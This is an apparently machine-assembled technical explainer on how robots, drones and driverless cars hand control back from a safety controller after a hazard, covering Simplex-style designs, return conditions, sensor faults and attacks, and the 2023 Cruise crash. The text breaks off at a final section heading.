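# Returning an autonomous system to normal operation after a hazard has been dealt with

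## What happens after a safety function has intervened

Factory robots, drones, driverless cars and other autonomous systems have safety functions that stop the machine, slow it or steer it away when a hazard comes near. Recovery consists of confirming that the hazard has gone, deciding whether the task may continue, and returning control to the part of the system that does the work. Engineers have written much more about stopping than about starting again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) found "relatively little work on switching control back" after a safety function had taken over.

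A robot arm is working in a fenced factory cell when a worker steps through the gate to pick up a dropped part. A sensor detects the open gate, and the arm stops. Half a minute later the worker walks out. The cell now looks safe, but the arm stays stopped and no work gets done. Deciding whether to restart it, and on what evidence, is separate from judging whether it was right to stop.

*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) uses the example of a welding cell shared by people and a robot, where supervising software assigns each hazard one of three phases. The hazard is inactive while nobody is near the arm, active when a worker enters, and mitigated once the arm has stopped. The stop remains in force after the worker leaves, and the hazard becomes inactive again only when the supervisor lifts the stop and the arm resumes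 its task.

Gleirscher and Peleska separate mitigation actions, which bring the system to a safe state, from resumption actions, which bring it back to a state that is both safe and productive. The two need different evidence. A supervisor can reasonably stop a robot arm on a suspicion of danger, since a needless stop loses only a little production, but restarting on a suspicion that the danger has passed could swing a heavy arm into somebody. The software also has to track every hazard separately, because a worker who has left the workbench may be standing beside the welder. With three hazards in the cell, there are up to 27 combinations of phases.

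### The Simplex architecture

Much of the research on handing control back starts from a design called Simplex, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). The version used in later papers has two controllers and a decision module that monitors the system and chooses which controller is in charge. The task controller performs well under normal conditions, but nobody has been able to prove it safe; it may be a neural network or code from an outside supplier. The safety controller is simpler and slower, and engineers have verified it. In a dissertation on the design, Crenshaw (2008) described the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

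The switch from the task controller to the safety controller is the intervention, and the switch in the other direction is the return.

The safety controller has to take over early enough to keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, so it has broken no rule, but it can no longer brake in time. The decision module therefore works with a narrower set of states than those that break no rule, called the recoverable region. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) defines a state as recoverable if the safety controller can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. The definition has no time limit because, in general, there is no bound on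 how long the safety controller will need to overcome the system's momentum.

Phan and colleagues work this out for a ground rover whose safety controller only brakes, as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The state is recoverable if that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A rover moving at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres, so it can still recover five metres from a wall, but at three metres a crash is unavoidable. The decision module checks the state only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the rover travels 0.4 metres between checks, so at that speed the module must intervene while the wall is at least 4.4 metres away.

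### The one-way switch

In the traditional form of Simplex, the safety controller "remains in control forever" after it intervenes, as Phan and colleagues put it. The switching logic has no rule for returning control to the task controller, so people have to re-enable it.

Leaving the new software switched off after it misbehaved was a sensible choice for the problem Sha and colleagues faced. They were writing about factories and defence systems whose managers kept outdated software because an upgrade might bring everything down. In one anecdote, a change to a plant's control code had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager refused to try another improvement. Simplex let such a plant try new software with trusted software as a backup. To demonstrate it, the team invited an audience to rewrite the software controlling an inverted pendulum (a rod balanced on its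 end) while it ran, and to include bugs. When new software misbehaves in these settings, the likely cause is a bug, which is still there after the trusted software has steadied the rod or the plant. Leaving the new software off also loses little, since the plant can run without the improvement.

A one-way switch is also easier to prove safe. The proof by Yang and colleagues goes from one check to the next. The task controller stays in control if every state it could reach before the next check is safe and every state it could be in at that check is recoverable. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over from a state that is still recoverable, so by definition the system remains safe. Adding a return means also proving that the task controller can run safely from any state in which it regains control.

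A one-way switch to a backup controller causes problems once the task controller is in everyday use and no longer an upgrade on trial. In *SOTER*, which presents a programming framework for robots, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had a drone fly repeatedly between four points under a widely used autopilot. The autopilot's low-level controller was tuned for speed. It flew well for most of the mission, but in fast manoeuvres it sometimes overshot onto paths that ran into obstacles. A one-way switch would have kept the drone on its slower controller after the first overshoot, and Desai and colleagues complained that existing designs had no "principled and safe way" to switch back.

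A less obvious drawback of not returning control is that the safety controller becomes more complex, because it may have to do the machine's job permanently. Phan and colleagues count among the benefits of a return that the designer can build a safety controller that deals mainly with safety and leave performance to the other controller. Their braking controller is an extreme case, since a rover that remained under its control would stay parked.

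Newer designs include a return to normal operation. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) give every robot in a group its own decision module, which can switch to the safety controller and back, and prove that the group stays safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists switching back once the system is "safe and stable" as one of the decision module's two basic actions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) returns control automatically once the system is well inside the safe region. Simplex is also still the starting point for containing learned controllers. For example, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a learned controller stays in control only while the safety conditions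 for its use hold.

### Returning too early and never returning

A system returns control too early if the cause of the intervention is still present. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This prevented a crash but did not revive the pilot. If the system had immediately returned control while the pilot was still unconscious, the aircraft could have drifted into a second dive.

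A failure to return to normal operation is harder to notice, because nobody gets hurt. Simplex proofs concern safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Finishing a job is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens eventually or by a deadline. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, requires a rover to visit all its targets within a set time, and notes that Simplex had not traditionally handled properties of this type. A rover that brakes for its first obstacle and stays there would pass the collision proof without visiting any targets.

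Operators can detect unnecessary stops if they track task completion as well as safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, separates four outcomes by whether the robot finished the task and whether it avoided an unacceptable violation. A robot that stops safely and never restarts is a "safe failure". The survey recommends dividing safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions, because a robot that keeps refusing to work can have a perfect safety record and still be useless.

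Designers cannot simply minimise both the risk of restarting too early and the length of the stop, because extra checks before a restart reduce that risk but take time.

### How long a safe state stays safe

A stopped machine is often not safe indefinitely, so leaving it stopped can be dangerous as well as costly. A safe state is a condition the system can hold with acceptable risk, most commonly a standstill; for road vehicles the usual term is minimal risk condition. What counts as acceptable depends on the place and on how much time has passed. A car that stops in its lane after a sensor fault may be in no danger of hitting anyone but may still hold up an ambulance, as stranded robotaxis have done.

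A hovering drone is safe until its battery runs low. Desai and colleagues therefore made battery charge a safety requirement, alongside avoiding obstacles. When the charge is low, the drone abandons its patrol and lands. The rover with the list of targets must likewise turn back to the last power station it visited while it still has enough energy to get there. Its navigation software guarantees that the way back will use no more energy than the way out did, so a rover that has spent 40 units of energy since the station needs at least 40 in reserve. Any energy it uses while waiting for an obstacle to clear presumably comes out of the same reserve.

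For some machines, stopping is immediately dangerous. The survey's examples include robots that are balancing, carrying a person, or holding something hot or fragile. Depending on the machine and the task, the least risky option may be to retreat in a controlled way, set the load down, or hand over to a human.

The choice of safe state also determines whether the system can return to normal operation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in templates for safety arguments produced for Britain's defence laboratory, distinguish a temporary halt in a recoverable safe state from an abort, which may end in a "non-recoverable safe failure state". They also warn that overzealous guards, meaning monitors that trigger too readily, can lead to unsafe behaviour in the wider system. A system that stops needlessly in the wrong place creates a new hazard.

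One response is to build a time limit for recovery into the design. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) defines an inner region where the normal controller may run and a larger region around it that is still safe. If the system is anywhere between the two boundaries, the safety controllers must return it to the inner region by a fixed deadline without letting it leave the outer one. This is a strong guarantee where recovery depends on the machine's own motion, but it does not help the robot arm much, because the arm is waiting for a worker to leave and no controller can set a deadline for that.

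### The steps of a recovery

The survey gives the order in its barest form. Recovery restores the conditions that the task needs, and the task resumes only after someone or something has resolved the problem and renewed the authority to proceed. A drone that has swerved around a tree may get through this in a second or two with no human involved, while a machine with a faulty controller may need days. Designers have to test the sequence before they rely on it. For the robot arm it runs as follows:

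1. Confirm that the hazard is gone. The worker has left and the gate is shut, but a colleague may have followed the worker in and still be behind the arm.
2. Check the return condition, the test that the machine itself must pass before the task controller gets it back. The arm has to be in a position from which its program can safely continue.
3. Make sure that the return will last. If someone is standing at the edge of the sensor's range, the arm could stop and start over and over, so the rules need a margin, a minimum wait or a limit on the number of attempts.
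4. Correct the cause. A worker fetching a dropped part leaves nothing to repair, whereas a controller that swung the arm too wide will probably do it again.
5. Obtain authority for the restart, which may come from an automatic rule or from a person at a reset button outside the fence.
6. Transfer control and lift the safety measures in stages, for instance by running the arm at reduced speed before it goes back to full production.

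## Confirming that the hazard is gone

An alarm clears when a sensor's reading drops back below a threshold, which is only indirect evidence that the hazard is gone. In the robot cell, a floor scanner may show an empty floor because the worker has left, or because the worker is crouching behind the welder to reach the dropped part. If the supervisor lifts the stop in the second case, it has acted on a false all-clear, a report that the hazard is gone when it is not.

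A hazard can seem to be gone because sensors have lost sight of it, but also because the safety measure is all that is holding it back. If a blocked fan makes a motor overheat at full load, the motor will cool and the temperature alarm will clear once the safety controller slows it, but it will overheat again at full load if the fan is still blocked. Similarly, the F-16 with the unconscious pilot was flying level only because the automatic system had pulled it up.

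A system can also misidentify what happened, check for the wrong hazard, and correctly find that hazard absent. For example, if a car's software wrongly concludes that the car brushed against something at its side, it may not check underneath.

### Faults that clear by themselves and faults that need repair

Sometimes the problem is in the sensor. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction from car safety standards such as ISO 26262. An intermittent fault, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, eventually goes away by itself, so waiting is a reasonable response. A permanent fault, such as a broken camera, lasts until somebody repairs it.

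Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of fault in a driving simulator. The task controller was a fast neural network that steered using three forward cameras, and the safety controller was a slower autopilot unaffected by a blocked camera. A monitor searched each image for patches of black pixels and reported the camera as blocked if they covered more than 10% of the image. Checking the camera rather than the road is useful because images from a blocked camera would not show pedestrians even if they were there.

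One study compared two rules for returning control to the neural network. The first weighed only the immediate gain in speed against the immediate risk of a collision. The second simulated possible futures, including how long faults and bad weather might last. With no camera faults, the short-sighted rule failed to finish 3 of 120 runs and the planning rule failed to finish 1. When the central camera went dark at a random moment and stayed dark, the failures rose to 33 and 6. The planning rule also carried a penalty for frequent switching, so accounting for how long a fault might last does not explain the whole gap. Still, a rule based only on present conditions has little way to tell a lasting fault from a passing one.

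An intermittent fault can also come back. In the simulation, sun and rain could block a camera on an open road but not in a tunnel. A camera that recovers as the car enters a tunnel may be blocked again when the car leaves, so the decision module should check whether the conditions that caused the fault have changed for good.

When a fault needs repair, software can continue to treat it as present even if the system seems to have recovered. An investigation report released by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) describes how its cars did this. Their software sorted malfunctions into five "degraded states", each defined by latched failures, which stayed on record after the symptom had passed. In the mildest state, a car could work until the end of the day. In the next, it could finish its trip under tighter limits and then had to go in for repair. In the other three, it had to stop and wait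 for a field team to collect it.

The evidence needed before a restart depends on which of these problems the designer is worried about:

- A confirmation window requires the reading to stay clear for a set time or number of readings. It catches brief dropouts, provided that the window is longer than a typical dropout.
- A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. A camera and a laser scanner behind the same muddy cover may both go blind at once.
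- An active test makes something happen whose correct result is known in advance. A technician can break the light beam at the gate and see whether the reading changes, and the supervisor can run the overheated motor at half load and watch its temperature. Where the safety measure is holding the hazard back, waiting will not reveal this, but a cautious test can.
- An inspection covers what no sensor can see, such as the space behind the arm, and damage that needs repair.

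### How much a clear reading is worth

Suppose a sensor misses a hazard in 5% of the readings taken while the hazard is present. If the misses are independent, the chance that three readings in a row all miss it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. But if the sensor misses hazards because it is stuck on "clear" on 5% of the occasions when one is present, the second and third readings repeat the first, and the chance of a false all-clear stays at 5%.

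Most real sensors probably miss hazards both at random and by sticking. If a sensor misses a hazard 5% of the time and one miss in ten comes from sticking, three clear readings leave a 0.51% chance of a false all-clear, and further readings cannot bring it below 0.5%. After that, a different kind of evidence helps more. Two sensors that each stick 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would both be stuck only 0.25% of the time. With a single such sensor, an active test that exposes nine stuck sensors in ten would cut the chance of an undetected stuck sensor from 5% to 0.5%.

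These figures give the chance of a clear report when the hazard is present. Somebody deciding on a restart needs to know how likely the hazard is to be present after a clear report, which also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Immediately after an intervention, the hazard is very likely to be present. If there is a 90% chance that the worker is still in the cell, and the sensor never raises a false alarm, a single clear reading lowers that chance to only 31%. Three independent clear readings lower it to about 0.1%. If the sensor is stuck, the chance stays at 31% however long the supervisor waits.

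A longer window also delays restarts that would have been safe. If the sensor raises a false alarm in 5% of readings when nobody is there, an empty cell passes a three-reading window at the first attempt 86% of the time, but a ten-reading window only 60% of the time. (Dwell times, which prevent rapid switching between modes, also impose a wait, but they are no evidence that a hazard has gone.)

### The Cruise accident

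On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car was crossing Market Street in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian at about 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car had reached 19.1 miles per hour and began braking about a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

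That stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The software was carrying out a second safety measure, meant to get the car out of traffic after a collision, rather than resuming the trip.

The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the error for the investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The car's collision software inferred the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only one of the pedestrian's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed the pedestrian beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact.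 It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

The car had evidence against the side-impact reading. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, the traction control reacted to her body resisting the car's movement. The car did stop, but only because one rear wheel had been turning at a different rate from the others. At 5.8 seconds the software treated this mismatch as a malfunction and entered a degraded state, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds without having found her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

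Exponent and Koopman differ on what mattered most. Exponent identified the side-impact error as the root cause of the second movement. It concluded that the software's intermittent failure to recognise a pedestrian did not contribute, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person anyway. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives more weight to the fact that the car lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and then hit something. Koopman argues that the car should therefore have stayed still at least until remote staff had approved a move. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

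Correcting the side-impact error would have kept the car from moving off again and dragging the pedestrian, though it would not have prevented the collision. Under Koopman's broader rule, a car may not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it. This rule would also cover collisions that the software misreads in other ways, but more cars would stand in traffic while they wait. Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets in earlier breakdowns may have encouraged designs that cleared the lane quickly, but still considers a brief wait after a collision justified.

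Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units and located the defect in the collision detection software. Cruise said that with its software update, the car "would have remained stationary". It installed the update first in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road. The report does not describe the new decision rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update corrected one misreading or made the car wait whenever it was in doubt. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven little more than five million miles, so road testing alone could easily have missed the problem.

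A person asked to confirm that the hazard is gone can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Designers need to know the error rate of remote assistants, just as they do for sensors. If the car had also needed confirmation from its own cameras, it might have detected the extended stop arms and stayed stopped.

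### When somebody falsifies the measurements

An attacker who controls some of the sensors can make them all miss the hazard at the same time, so the calculation for independent readings no longer applies. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out what a monitor must be able to observe for its verdict of "safe" to be meaningful. Runtime assurance is the family of designs that includes Simplex. The paper's example is a mobile phone network in which a learned task controller balances the load between cells and a verified safety controller takes over when a cell nears overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, some of which an attacker could own.

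If two thermometers in a room disagree and one may be false, nobody can tell which is right. With three, of which at most one is false, the two that agree give the temperature. Tolerating q false thermometers takes at least 2q + 1, so that one remains after any 2q are removed. Al-Eryani's condition extends this to systems that the sensors measure only indirectly, by requiring that the remaining measurements still determine the system's state after any 2q channels are removed.

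The number doubles because the attacker needs to hide only some of the traces of the danger. If the traces appear on 2q channels, the attacker erases them from the q it controls, and the remaining traces look like tampering with the other q. The data then fit a safe network and an overloaded one equally well, so the monitor cannot distinguish between them even with better software or more computing power.

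A monitor only needs to determine the quantities in which the safety limit is expressed. Al-Eryani writes these as Hx, where x is the full state and H selects or combines the parts that matter. A change z in the state may go undetected after 2q channels are removed as long as Hz = 0, because such a change does not affect safety. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if every cell mattered, two if only one particular cell did, and three if the limit applied to the total load.

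Al-Eryani then simulated an attack on two channels when the monitor could tolerate only one. One monitor picked a single explanation of the data, and the attacker could steer its choice. Its estimate of the disturbance shrank while the actual disturbance passed the safety limit of 1 at step 16 and later reached 52.9. The monitor never intervened in the 30 steps. A more cautious monitor, which acted on the worst state that fitted the data, switched to the safety controller at step 13, and the disturbance peaked at 0.58. A monitor using a standard least-squares estimate also intervened in time, at step 14, so the attack does not defeat every monitor. The proof shows that no monitor using those channels alone can catch every unsafe case without also interrupting some safe ones.

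The analysis concerns interventions, but a return depends on the same verdict. A cautious decision module would keep the safety controller in charge until even the worst state consistent with the readings was safe. The drawback is that the system may spend far too long in safety mode. If measurement noise is at most v, the cautious monitor avoids needless interventions only if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

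Here γ measures how clearly safety-relevant changes show up in the remaining channels, τ is the disturbance at which the monitor intervenes, and τ₀ is the highest disturbance at which the task controller should be free to work. In the simulated network, γ was 0.913 and the gap between the two thresholds was 0.1, so the condition holds for noise up to about 0.046. With more noise the network stays safe, but the monitor starts taking control unnecessarily. An attacker who can raise the disturbance to τ can force an intervention at any time, and could presumably delay the return to normal operation in the same way.

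Old evidence can also mislead. The monitor reconstructs the state from a window of readings, and its raw estimate describes the start of that window. When Al-Eryani did not project this estimate forward to the present, the cautious monitor intervened at step 18, two steps after the network had passed its limit. A confirmation window can have a similar weakness. If the robot cell's supervisor averages ten seconds of readings, a worker who steps back in during the last second will barely change the average.

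The attack assumes that the attacker knows the system's equations exactly. When that knowledge was off by 1%, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials, and when it was off by 0.5%, in 76%. The network model is small and simplified, so the figures would differ elsewhere. The useful part is the method of checking which dangers a given set of sensors could miss.

Comparing untrusted sources with one another is not enough to confirm that a hazard is gone. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched. When one agent's report was wrong, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker fed all five a consistent but false picture, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network went far past its limit.

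Measurements that the attacker could not falsify helped much more. The simulated network had six handset channels and two base-station counters, which handsets could not forge. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one false handset channel. With a third counter, it could tolerate all six being false at once, because the counters alone were enough to determine the state. A gate switch on separate wiring could help in a similar way in the robot cell, since tampering with the cameras would not change its reading, but the switch would show only whether the gate was shut, not whether anybody was still inside.

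## Setting the condition for handing control back

Once the hazard has gone, the decision module still has to check the machine's own state before handing control back. For example, a drone may have passed the tree it swerved to avoid but still be flying too fast for its task controller to steer it around the next bend.

The simplest candidate for the return condition is the opposite of the intervention condition. If the decision module intervenes when the drone comes too close to an obstacle, it could return control as soon as the drone is no longer too close. Phan and colleagues treat something like this as the minimum. They write FSC(s, a) for the intervention condition, which holds if the task controller's command a would make the module intervene in state s. For the return condition, RSC(s), they require

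RSC(s) ⇒ not FSC(s, a), for every state s and every command a

This condition is already slightly stricter than the opposite of the condition for intervening, because returning control has to be safe whatever the task controller proposes next, while an intervention depends only on the command it is proposing now.

### Why the minimum is rarely enough

A return condition that only just meets this requirement can be safe but nearly useless. For example, when the braking rover described earlier is moving at 4 metres per second, its safety controller takes over if the wall is less than 4.4 metres away.

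Suppose the rover is 4.35 metres from the wall at one check, and the safety controller starts to brake. After 0.3 seconds the rover is 3.24 metres from the wall and moving at 3.4 metres per second. It now needs 2.89 metres to stop and would travel 0.34 metres before the next check, a total of 3.23 metres. That is less than the distance to the wall, so the intervention condition no longer holds and the module returns control. If the task controller keeps the same speed, the rover is 2.90 metres from the wall at the next check. The safety controller then has to take over again, and it stops the rover one centimetre from the wall.

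The rover did not crash, but the task controller was in control for only a tenth of a second, during which it drove toward the wall. Control returned so early because braking reduces the distance at which the module intervenes, even though the rover is still pointing the wrong way. A useful return condition needs an extra margin so that the task controller can make progress before the next intervention. However, a larger margin keeps the slower safety controller in control for longer.

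One way to add the margin is to require a delay. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the decision module returns control if the task controller's next command would keep the robot in the safe region and a minimum time has passed since the intervention. The other rules in this section measure the margin by the machine's state or its predicted path.

### A smaller region inside the safe one

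SOTER, the robot programming framework by Desai and colleagues, defines two regions. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule, such as every position where the drone is not touching an obstacle. Inside it lies a smaller return region. The decision module runs once every monitoring period, written Δ, and applies this rule:

- If the safety controller is in charge and the state is in the return region, return control to the task controller.
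- If the task controller is in charge and any possible series of commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ, switch to the safety controller.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The look-ahead covers two periods because one period passes before the module's next check and the safety controller may take another to start. In the framework's code example, the module runs every 150 milliseconds, so it looks 300 milliseconds ahead. A drone flying at a steady 5 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in that time.

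The safety guarantee depends on several properties, which the designer has to establish in advance. P1a concerns timing: the decision module must run every Δ, and both controllers must run at least that often. The other three concern the regions:

- P2a: from any state in the safe set, the safety controller keeps the system in the safe set forever.
- P2b: from any state in the safe set, the safety controller eventually brings the system into the return region and keeps it there for at least Δ, long enough for a check to find it there.
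- P3: from any state in the return region, no controller whatsoever could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The proof shows, from one check to the next, that either the safety controller is in charge and the state is safe, or the task controller is in charge and nothing it does could take the system out of the safe set within Δ. While the safety controller is in charge, P2a keeps the system safe. When control returns to the task controller, P3 guarantees two safe periods, and the next check comes after one. If that check finds no danger within 2Δ, the task controller can continue for another period. If it does, the previous check still guarantees one more safe period, during which the safety controller starts, and P2a applies again.

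This proof does not use P2b. P2b is included so that the task controller eventually gets control back, but it sets no limit on how long that takes. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* sets a fixed recovery deadline, which is in effect a stricter version of P2b.

The proof does not depend on how the task controller works. The drawback is that the decision module has to allow for the worst action the controller could take. If a drone is flying along a wall, the module must allow for a sudden turn into the wall, even if the autopilot would never make one.

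P3 also guarantees the task controller only one monitoring period of control after a return, because the module may intervene again at the next check. A designer can require a longer minimum by making the return region smaller, but for obstacle avoidance Desai and colleagues chose the largest region that P3 allows, which is exactly the set of states where the intervention test detects no danger. They warn that combining a large return region with a short monitoring period may cause more switching, and they leave the choice to the programmer.

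Their battery rule has a much wider gap. The module intervenes when the charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, falls below what the drone needs to land from its maximum height. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%. The landing controller cannot recharge the drone, so P2b presumably depends here on a charger or a person on the ground.

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) adapted the framework to the widely used Robot Operating System and measured the look-ahead in waypoints, the successive points on a planned route. A simulated drone stayed further from the walls when the module checked the next two waypoints instead of one. In another test, ground robots had separate monitors for collisions, for leaving the permitted area and for low battery. The programmer had to rank these by hand to decide which safety controller would run if several monitors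 detected danger. With a ranking like this, control may pass to another safety controller instead of the task controller when one hazard ends.

### What SOTER achieved with drones

Desai and colleagues timed a drone on the route between four points described earlier. Going from the first point to the last took an average of 10 seconds under the task controller alone, which could hit obstacles, and 24 seconds under the safety controller alone. With switching in both directions, it took 14 seconds. Switching made the trip 40% longer than under the task controller alone, but avoided most of the delay that a permanent switch to the safety controller would have caused.

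They then ran 104 hours of simulation, in which a drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between random points in a model city. The task controller was in charge more than 96% of the time. A safety controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, or about once an hour. So the drone kept working even with the largest permitted return region, unlike the rover in the wall example. One likely reason is that the drone's safety controller steered it back towards open space, while the rover's only braked.

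There were also 34 crashes, about one every three hours. In every case the decision module had switched to the safety controller, but the computer did not run the safety controller in time. The software relied on ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee that a program will run by a deadline, so P1a did not hold. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which provides this guarantee, would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work.

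The 109 interventions were successful by definition, so the 34 crashes seem to be in addition to them. If so, the safety controller started too late in 34 of 143 switches, or about one in four.

### Predicting what the task controller will do

Phan and colleagues offer two return rules in Neural Simplex, their version of the Simplex architecture for neural-network controllers. The first simulates the task controller for T steps from the current state and returns control to it if no intervention would occur in that time. They set T to 10 for an inverted pendulum and for an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes.

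Because this rule is based on what the actual task controller would do, it can return control sooner than SOTER's. The drone flying along a wall could return to autopilot if the simulation showed it continuing along the wall. But the designer needs a good model of the machine and a copy of the task controller that can run in simulation. If the machine behaves unpredictably, simulating a single path is not enough. Phan and colleagues suggest an automated check of the possible paths instead, which may take a lot of computing.

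A simulation can also miss the fault that caused the intervention. If a loose cable is reversing the steering commands, a simulation that assumes working steering will predict a smooth drive. So the check that the hazard is gone has to cover such faults separately.

Insulin goes on lowering blood sugar long after the dose, and the safety controller can only switch the pump off and cannot remove insulin already in the body. Phan and colleagues therefore call a state recoverable only if blood sugar would never fall too low with the pump off from then on, which they check by simulating until blood sugar starts to rise. Because this definition accounts for the delay, the return rule only has to establish that the system will stay in recoverable states for ten steps under the task controller.

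The second, simpler rule returns control if the current state is more than a set distance from the nearest state in which the module would intervene. (The printed formula uses the furthest such state, which must be an error, because one distant state of this kind would then be enough to permit a return.) Phan and colleagues report that the exact distance and number of simulated steps made little difference to how their systems behaved.

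### The rover in numbers

Phan and colleagues used the distance rule for a small rover that drives to a target through a field of round obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, brakes at up to 1.6 metres per second squared and chooses a new command every 0.1 seconds. Its braking distance at top speed is 0.8² / (2 × 1.6), or 0.2 metres. The two thresholds at that speed are:

| Term | Intervention | Return |
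|---|---|---|
| Distance to keep from any obstacle after stopping | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Braking distance from 0.8 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowance for parts of obstacles between two sensor beams | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Five steps at top speed (5 × 0.8 × 0.1) | none | 0.40 m |
| Total clearance | 0.41 m | 0.81 m |

The module compares the clearance that the rover would have one step later with the intervention threshold. A rover heading straight for an obstacle at top speed gets 0.08 metres closer with each step, so the safety controller takes over when the current clearance is below 0.49 metres. If normal operation resumes at a clearance of 0.81 metres, the rover could drive straight at an obstacle at top speed for half a second before the safety controller took over again.

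The return threshold is always based on the rover's top speed, while the intervention threshold is based on its actual speed. When the rover is stationary, its braking distance is zero and the intervention threshold falls to 0.21 metres, but it still needs 0.81 metres of clearance before its task controller can resume control. This prevents the premature return in the wall example, where slowing down was enough to satisfy the return condition.

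A safety controller that only brakes would leave the rover stuck. In this experiment, the safety controller stopped the rover, picked a safe direction at random, turned and drove off. The rover kept driving until the clearance reached 0.81 metres, but if it came too close to something else first, the controller repeated these steps.

Handing control back could take a long time. The safety controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in charge for 70,974 steps in total, an average of about 156 steps, or nearly 16 seconds, in each of those runs. In a separate test where the task controller drove alone, a whole run lasted 139 steps on average. A random search for open space probably caused part of the delay, but the demanding return threshold must also have contributed.

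In a narrow space, the threshold could be impossible to meet. The rover is 0.2 metres wide, so in the middle of a corridor 1.5 metres wide it has 0.65 metres of clearance on each side. The task controller may drive there at top speed. But after an intervention, the rover cannot reach the threshold of 0.81 metres anywhere in the corridor, and the safety controller would have to find the way out. Designers should check that the machine can satisfy the return condition everywhere it works.

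### Estimating the margin from the current rate of change

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used a similar rule for a small electricity network whose voltage has to stay within limits. They describe safety with a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in unsafe states and that the safety controller provably keeps from becoming negative. The decision module returns control if

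h ≥ m × η × |ḣ|

where η is the length of a step, ḣ is the current rate of change of h, and m is the number of steps that the task controller should get. If h is changing by 0.5 per second, a step lasts 0.1 seconds and m is 5, then h must be at least 0.25. A second condition requires every variable to be far enough from its own upper and lower limits that no command could push it past them within m steps.

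The rover's rule assumes the fastest possible approach to an obstacle, whereas this rule assumes that h will keep changing at its current rate. This one therefore hands control back sooner, but with less certainty that another intervention won't soon follow. Damare and colleagues note that using the highest possible rate instead would guarantee m steps without an intervention, but might leave the safety controller in charge for longer than desired.

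The current rate can be misleading just before the handover. If the safety controller has steadied the network, ḣ is close to zero, and almost any positive h satisfies the condition. The task controller may then move the system much faster than the safety controller did.

### Checking each command at run time

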